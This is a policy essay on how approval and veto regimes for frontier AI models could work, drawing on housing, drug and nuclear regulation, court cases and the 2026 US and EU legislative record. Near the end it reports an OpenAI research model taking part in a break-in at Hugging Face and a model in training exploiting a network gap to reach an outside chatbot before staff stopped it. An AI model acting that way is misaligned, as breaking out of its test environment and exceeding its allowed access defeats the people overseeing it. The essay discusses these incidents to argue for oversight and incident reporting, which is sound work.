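No American statute gives any body the power to refuse a model, so models do not yet have to pass a series of approvals. Many bodies could gain that power in future, because the 50 states, the federal government, the EU and China are all interested in regulating AI. The harm they would do depends on what a refusal blocks. One refusal can make a whole power line useless by leaving a one-mile gap in it, whereas a model banned in one country can still be used in others.

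Suppose ten jurisdictions of equal size each approve 90% of applications, independently of one another. A power line that needs all ten approvals has a 35% chance of being built. An AI model that needs each jurisdiction's approval only to be sold there will reach 90% of its market on average. But if the developer's home jurisdiction can stop the company from training a model or using it internally, a refusal there stops the model everywhere. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover both training and internal use.

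Ten states that enforce the same rule are little more of an obstacle than one state, much as the fire authority added no obstacle beyond the vetoes of the mayor and the council. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. Under that version, the act's emergency orders would have been the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. A later revision would instead leave stricter state laws in place, which makes veto points more likely to accumulate.

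Repeated approvals could hurt AI more than they hurt construction. A railway needs its consents once and may run for a century, whereas an AI developer releases a new model every few months and could need approval for each one. If a better model replaces the current one nine months after it is finished, a three-month review uses up a third of its useful life, and its replacement faces the same delay.

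### Who would sue

The state laws leave enforcement to attorneys general, so a neighbour or a rival cannot sue under them. Under a federal licensing law, outsiders could use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a licence to release a model, as opponents of highways and dams already do with those projects. Plaintiffs would still need standing, and judges would probably turn away someone whose only injury is a risk that everyone faces. A competitor could more easily show a particular loss. Unless Congress restricted these lawsuits, a law that required approval would encourage them in a way that a disclosure rule does not.

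In the proposals so far, the developer is the one who sues. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a hearing at which the commerce secretary would have to justify an emergency order. Courts might therefore restrain the regulator instead of holding up the release. A slow court would help the developer only if the model could stay on the market during the case, and the senators have not published text that settles this.

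Mark and Scher (2025) consider approval rules sound policy. Their paper, *Governing AI R&D*, reviews the arguments developers could use against such rules in court. They think an approval system would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but only if Congress passed a new law to authorise it. An order to keep AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because courts presume that such restraints on speech are unconstitutional. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein brought a free-speech challenge against the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court agreed that the software was speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent.

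On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Colorado from enforcing its AI Act (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Elon Musk had sued over the act, and the Justice Department had intervened (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*).

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers. Such lawsuits come after the harm, so they can make a company more cautious but do not delay a release while a court reviews it.

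### Blame and the missing threshold

If an official clears a model and someone uses it to attack a hospital, the official will be easy to identify. Most patients who would have benefited from a delayed model will never know that they missed out. So the condition about blame probably holds for AI, with higher stakes than in housing.

But officials would also face unusual pressure to approve models. Developers can complain to the president, millions of customers notice when a product disappears, and an official who holds back an American model may get the blame if a Chinese one overtakes it. Applicants without such allies, like the small research group in 1a3orn's story, would suffer most from official caution.

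AI safety rules most resemble the review processes in housing, infrastructure and energy in their open-ended standards. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The principle is sensible, but two honest experts could apply it to the same model and disagree. The NRC could compare the cost of a shield with the value of the radiation dose it would avert, at $5,200 per person-rem, but there is no agreed unit for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon.

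In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that a drug's risks are limited because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model can receive a nearly infinite range of inputs. He doubts that any government programme could certify a model as safe. If he is right, an official who has to certify safety can always justify one more test.

Salib defends vague terms by arguing that nobody yet knows the best precautions, so a precise rule could soon be out of date. 1a3orn's engineer had that problem. Careful drafting can reduce the difficulty but probably not remove it, because a developer may never be able to finish the work under a vague standard and may work on the wrong danger under a precise one.

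A deadline helps only if the law also specifies what happens once the deadline passes. A bill examined by the law firm King & Spalding would give the National Security Agency 21 days to test a model. The bill does not require the company to wait for the results before releasing the model, but it does not specify what happens if the tests run late or the company disputes them. Even a clear deadline may not hold, as the wind developers found when they negotiated with the Defense Department.

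### Auditors, incumbents and professions

Firms that audit AI developers would have a financial interest in the reviews continuing, like the consultants who write environmental studies. But a developer chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor also has reason to let most models pass. To guard against this, the July bill required Congress's own auditors to report each year on whether the firms were still independent of the industry.

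Lyons expects established developers to gain more, because they can absorb costs that keep out start-ups. He points out that Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $50 million.

The frontier laws mostly avoid this by placing their heaviest duties on the largest companies. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. A large company gains little from a burden that its smaller rivals escape, but it would gain from a licence that every competitor needed. If officials issued only a few such licences, investors would pay for them as they once paid for taxi permits.

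Tabarrok thinks that copyright holders and drivers' unions will benefit more from regulation than future generations will. At a congressional hearing in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news organisations and the country singer Garth Brooks. Professions have won some protection since then, mainly in rules about how people use AI. In 2025, for example, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional. But to use safety review the way building unions use CEQA, a union or publisher would need a legal right to delay a model, and no frontier AI law grants one.

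### No neighbours, rich developers and foreign rivals

An AI model has no fixed site, so homeowners don't fear for their property values and planning boards don't have to hold hearings. People can object in person to a data centre, but blocking its construction does not stop the model.

The balance of organised interests also differs. In housing, the opponents live near the proposed building, while the people who would benefit are scattered. AI rules would burden a handful of very rich companies and protect everyone else a little. Olson's theory predicts too few rules here. AI rules could still pass during a period of alarm, as environmental laws did in the 1970s, but they could then weaken once only the companies were still paying attention.

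Unlike a block of flats, an AI research team can move to another country. Fear of foreign rivals also limits how much delay a government will tolerate, even when the delay would be worthwhile. Those rivals can face delays too, since Chinese companies must register a chatbot before offering it to the public.

### Two retreats

The record is short, but legislators have loosened two of the most ambitious AI laws. If AI rules worked like a ratchet, legislators would often add requirements and rarely remove them.

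Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and on the businesses that used their systems, and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite reservations and that attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session. Legislators did, however, delay its start from February to June 2026.

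Four days after the court order, sponsors introduced a replacement. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. From January 2027, companies must tell people when such a system is involved. After an unfavourable decision, they must also explain the system's role and let the person ask for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

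Colorado took two weeks to replace a law it had argued over for two years. Replacing the law was easier because it had never taken effect. No consultant had built a business on its impact assessments, and nobody had yet used its protections. Colorado's experience is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to repeal a rule that had been in force for ten years.

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover many of the same uses as Colorado's law, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and national authorities had been slow to start. This fits Frazier's complaint that governments write procedures they cannot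 carry out.

The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The same legislation also banned AI tools that undress people in photographs (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. The criticism seems fair, because most of the duties are still due to apply. The Commission's power to withdraw a general-purpose model, which matters more for frontier AI, came into force on schedule.

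### Where rules have grown

Rules for frontier models have expanded. California required disclosure, Illinois added audits, and in about six months the bills in Congress went from requiring disclosure to proposing a power to block releases.

Much of this followed Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public because tests showed that it could find and exploit weaknesses throughout the digital economy. By early May, Lyons reports, an administration that had championed the industry was considering government approval of new models. It issued its executive order in June. Lyons instead concluded from the episode that companies will police themselves when the stakes are high, but one company's decision about one model is weak evidence of what its competitors would do.

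The sequence resembles the growth of nuclear rules after the fire at Browns Ferry. But Congress has so far enacted none of the stricter proposals. The administration imposed its controls on models informally and has been able to relax them just as easily.

A rule can also come to cover more companies without a vote, as training gets cheaper. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029. Unless someone raised it, a threshold that at first covered a few very large companies would then cover many smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold by regulation.

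### Vetoes in the legislature

The opposite worry is that legislatures have too many veto points to pass a safety law, or to correct one that has gone out of date. The Senate negotiations support this worry. According to Stan, Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the law should go. Everett and Gold reported that by the end of the month it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. The three people negotiating all wanted some kind of law, but they struggled to agree even before a bill had to get past the House, a filibuster or the president.

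The history of steamboat regulation suggests how long a poor law can last. Congress first required steamboat inspections in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati left about 150 people dead or missing, but the law did not define a safe boiler. Congress wrote detailed standards in 1852, a month after another disaster. It put inspection under a strong national authority only in 1871, six years after the overloaded *Sultana* exploded and killed well over a thousand people.

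Britain kept a vehicle safety rule too long. In 1865 Parliament limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, and two in towns, because it feared that heavy steam engines would frighten horses. It kept those limits until 1896, although engineers had developed much lighter motor cars by then. Veto points don't fully explain the delay, since a British government with a majority could have acted sooner, and the railways and the horse trade welcomed the restrictions.

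Even three years would be a long time to leave a mistaken AI rule in place. An agency can update rules faster than Congress can, but it has to publish a proposal, answer comments and prepare for lawsuits. Mark and Scher warn that this procedure may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of its first three sets of rules, long enough for a developer to release another model or two. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and argue that acting only after a disaster may be too late with AI.

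Even when Congress cannot act, officials can limit what companies do with frontier models. They imposed the restrictions of June 2026, the strongest veto over American AI models so far, without any new statute.

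## Designing AI review that ends in a decision

The June 2026 restrictions had no published standard, deadline or right of appeal. A statute could provide all three, but legislators would first have to decide when a review justifies the delay.

### When a review pays for its delay

Let p be the chance that a new model causes a disaster if nobody reviews it, q the share of that risk a review would remove, and L the loss from the disaster. On average, the review saves pqL. If the model would bring yearly benefits of b, beyond what existing models already provide, and the review takes d years, the delay costs bd. The review pays if

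pqL > bd

If we use invented figures of 1% for p, 50% for q, $1,000 billion for L and $20 billion a year for b, the review saves $5 billion on average. Three months of delay costs the same amount, so the review is worth having only if it takes less than three months. If p is only 0.1%, the limit falls to nine days.

A regulator should also apply the rule to each extra month, because reviewers tend to find the most obvious problems first. Suppose the first month removes 40% of the risk and the next two months remove only another 10%. The first month saves $4 billion and costs about $1.7 billion. The other two save $1 billion and cost $3.3 billion, so the review should end after one month.

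Reviewers will also refuse some harmless models. If they refuse one harmless model in ten, and each would have brought $15 billion of benefits after the review, these mistakes cost about $1.5 billion per application. The longest worthwhile delay then falls from three months to about nine weeks.

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to delay releasing an AI model. A company can release a delayed model later, and it can switch off a harmful one that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model whose files people have downloaded. Some people argue that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it justifies any delay. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If delay also carries some chance of extinction, the expected loss is infinite either way, and comparing the two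 can't show whether to wait.

Nobody has measured p or q for an AI model, but the rule is still useful for working out what a proposal assumes. For example, with the other figures unchanged, someone who wants a six-month review has to believe that p is at least 2%.

### The case for a binding veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that review fails when the reviewer only publishes its findings and leaves the decision to the company. The paper is about military uses of AI research, but much of its argument also applies to the release of models. Universities and companies produce ethics statements and impact assessments, but nobody involved has the authority to stop a harmful project, and eventually the paperwork takes the place of a decision. Everyone can blame someone else, and an institution that holds back loses money to one that does not.

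The paper illustrates the second problem with a small model in which competing institutions choose how much restraint to exercise. With the default values, they settle at 15% of full restraint. Adding a veto raises restraint to whatever level the rules require. But the model assumes that the veto works, so the result is not evidence that a real one would.

Their historical examples are better evidence. For 40 years, US government doctors observed Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. After the scandal broke in 1972, the government required institutions receiving federal research money to have boards that could refuse or halt studies on people. Sahoo and colleagues credit these boards with preventing similar abuses, but acknowledge that the boards vary in quality and cannot control how others use the findings.

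Under their proposal, an institution would define narrow triggers for a veto in advance, a committee would decide, and applicants could appeal. The veto would cover the transfer and use of research, but not inquiry or publication. These limits would prevent much of what went wrong in housing. But they also want to let communities at risk from a technology block projects, which could add many veto players. One of their triggers is also a "credible" risk of military use, which a determined objector could interpret very broadly.

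### What drug approval takes for granted

People who want a veto over AI models often cite the Food and Drug Administration. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the agency's method "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The veto gives companies a reason to test properly. It has the most influence over a company that will soon need approval for another product, because a good reputation can shorten the next review. Frontier developers are in that position because they release new models every few months.

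Other features of drug approval suit AI badly. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a customer can retrain an approved model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when such changes make it a new product. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it will occur, while AI reviewers may have to imagine a disaster before they can test for it. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but none assumed a large enough fall in house prices. A failed drug also does little harm on a shelf, whereas a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it.

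Carpenter and Ezell think these obstacles may be temporary. Frontier training is so expensive that few companies attempt it, and data centre owners can notice very large training runs. The federal government also began without a veto over most medicines. A 1906 law let it inspect drugs already on sale and remove dangerous ones. After drug disasters and improvements in testing, it began requiring approval before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators could also start with reports and tests, and add a veto when the tests are good enough to support one. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach could go badly wrong if society cannot easily recover from the first AI disaster.

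Approving a product on condition that the company finishes the tests later is a compromise that can leave the tests undone for years. Of 85 such commitments attached to drugs that the agency approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26, or 31%, five years later. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times in those five years.

### Models the reviewer never sees

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) doubts that any national regulator could monitor AI development well enough. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can visit. Anyone can copy a model's files in seconds, and a training run on rented computers looks much like weather forecasting. A strict national rule would therefore slow the companies that obey it while others catch up. If a foreign company would soon release an equally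 dangerous model, a review only postpones the disaster, and q is close to zero.

Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Training it on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Koonin is probably right that a training run of that size is easy to hide. Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful because the largest runs are harder to hide, but smaller models keep improving.

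Koonin rejects approval before release and prefers something like bank examiners, officials with continuous, confidential access to a company's test results and incident reports who could require changes before a problem became a crisis. He admits that banks are easier to supervise, since they need a charter and deposit insurance, while an AI company could move abroad. He also worries that the record-keeping could turn into "compliance theater". An examiner who can keep demanding changes, in private and without a time limit, could also gain a veto that outsiders cannot see.

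### Deadlines

The best evidence on deadlines comes from drug approval. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that the Food and Drug Administration uses to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promises to decide most applications on time. The first targets were twelve months for standard drugs and six for urgent ones. Congress's auditors found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The extra staff probably mattered as much as the targets. The Defense Department also had deadlines for reviewing wind farms, but it ignored them.

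Deadlines may also have made some decisions worse. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would withdraw such a drug for safety reasons were about five times as high. The agency disputed some of the data, and withdrawals are rare, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, the result is what one would expect if reviewers rushed.

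If a missed deadline counts as approval, a reviewer who is still unsure on the last day has a reason to refuse. If it counts as refusal, an official can block a model by doing nothing. A law could instead allow one short extension, with written reasons, and then, if there is still no decision, let the company release the model to a limited group of customers whose use it can monitor. Even that would be too lenient for a model that is dangerous even with few users.

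### How many people must agree

The quickest way to get a decision is to let one person make it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes close to this. An advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Responsibility is clear, but the leaders also want to sell the model. A government official would not have that conflict, but could turn against a whole industry, as happened with wind power.

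A panel depends less on one person's views, but it can again require several approvals, whose probabilities multiply. Suppose five approvers judge independently, and each has a 90% chance of approving a safe model and a 30% chance of approving a dangerous one.

| Votes needed | Safe model passes | Dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59% | 0.2% |
| Four of five | 92% | 3% |
| Three of five | 99% | 16% |

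If 1% of models are dangerous, a disaster costs $1 trillion and a safe model brings $15 billion in benefits, requiring four votes gives the best result on average. Unanimity becomes better only when a disaster would cost more than about $17 trillion. Real approvers would not be fully independent, so a panel would protect people less than the table shows.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, consider the same choice for an international agreement enforced by AI chips that would not run forbidden computations. If every major power must agree to a new rule, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. If a majority is enough, the others can combine against one country, for instance by slowing down the type of chip it uses. A veto in this scheme blocks new restrictions rather than new models, as it would in a licensing system. Before handing out vetoes, reformers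 who want a more cautious system should therefore ask what happens when the approvers disagree.

### Rules that expire and thresholds that move

Aarne and Petrie would keep such rules up to date by having each version expire, perhaps after three months. The chips would then lock until they received a new version. One country could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others gave it what it wanted. Their proposal would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules unchanged. If there were only three powers, however, two could still threaten the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a fallback that would always permit small computations.

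The drug fee law expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time. The renewals let Congress adjust the deadlines, but the agency depends so heavily on the fees that legislators can attach unrelated provisions to a bill that must pass. An AI law without such a source of money might lapse because a divided Congress could not agree on a replacement.

A threshold can also change without a new vote. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only when software can handle most of the compliance work. Its example is a ban on exporting models with certain risky abilities. The ban would start a month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify these models for $10,000 or less per model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%.

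This would keep costs down for small companies, but people would still have to sort the real cases from the false alarms. If ten models in 1,000 have the risky abilities, a test with a 1% error rate will catch nearly all ten and also flag about ten harmless ones. LawAI acknowledges that a secretary who disliked the ban could also delay it by never making the finding.

### Who may appeal and who checks

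A law can limit lawsuits by narrowing who has standing to sue. It might let a developer appeal a refusal within 30 days, and let outsiders sue only if a release would harm them in particular. Most people then couldn't challenge a reckless approval, so the law could give that right to a state attorney general or a scientific panel and require a quick ruling.

Outside verifiers are another check on both the company and the regulator, provided they are independent. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of independence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories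 polluted less.

An AI regulator could assign and pay verifiers in the same way. Rechecking their work would be harder than measuring a chimney's smoke a second time. A verifier can also become a veto point. If the law requires a verifier's report before release and only three firms are licensed, developers will have to queue for them.

### Approving in advance or stopping quickly

A stop order spares harmless models the delay, but it works only if someone notices the harm in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company has tried to combine the two approaches internally. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

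The early reviews matter because models can do damage before their release. In July 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI research model that the company had no plans to release took the leading part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government that reviewed only public releases would never have examined it. Staff use is also risky because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

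OpenAI has also built a central stop system for research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the stop system itself fails. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a gap in the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have helped little without a clear rule about when to use it.

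Under the invented figures used earlier, a stop order that prevented even 10% of the loss from a disaster would save $1 billion on average, while a mistaken week-long halt would cost about $0.4 billion. A three-month review only breaks even, so the stop order is the better choice for harm that builds up slowly. It is useless when a single step can cause the harm, such as publishing the files of a model that can help design a weapon, so a short review before that step makes more sense. A government stop order also depends on the company's cooperation, or on a switch that a hacker or a hostile official could misuse.

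Companies can use their own powers to stop training when they want to. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August, and that after the September incident it stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. But a company that reviews itself can also decide to continue training, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

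Outside rules could require companies to justify continuing training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. Ideally, they would write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because nobody can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those in aviation. A regulator that demanded one today would risk repeating the problem with ALARA, because it could always ask for more evidence.

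### Preparing without deciding yet

Winter and Bullock, both of LawAI, would put off most of these choices. Under their proposal of "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later by hiring experts, collecting information from companies and passing laws that grant flexible powers. They oppose licensing modeled on drug approval, because rules are hard to change once they exist and governments predict technology badly. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also oppose simply waiting, because governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing.

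They would spend almost any amount of public money on this preparation. They think AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the expense. But they underrate the shortage of experts. Whatever the budget, an expert who spends a year on a useless programme is unavailable for a useful one during that time.

A bigger problem is that powers held in reserve may not stay in reserve, as the administration's voluntary testing programme showed. Someone must still decide when to regulate. If that decision takes a vote in Congress, it is subject to every veto point in the legislature, and if one official can make it alone, companies have to guess what that official will do.

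A legislature could settle part of this in advance by specifying what event activates a power and when the power lapses. For example, a confirmed escape of a model from its test environment could give a regulator the power to stop similar tests, which would lapse after 90 days. Officials would first have to learn of the escape. After the Hugging Face break-in, Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's head of US policy, said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate.
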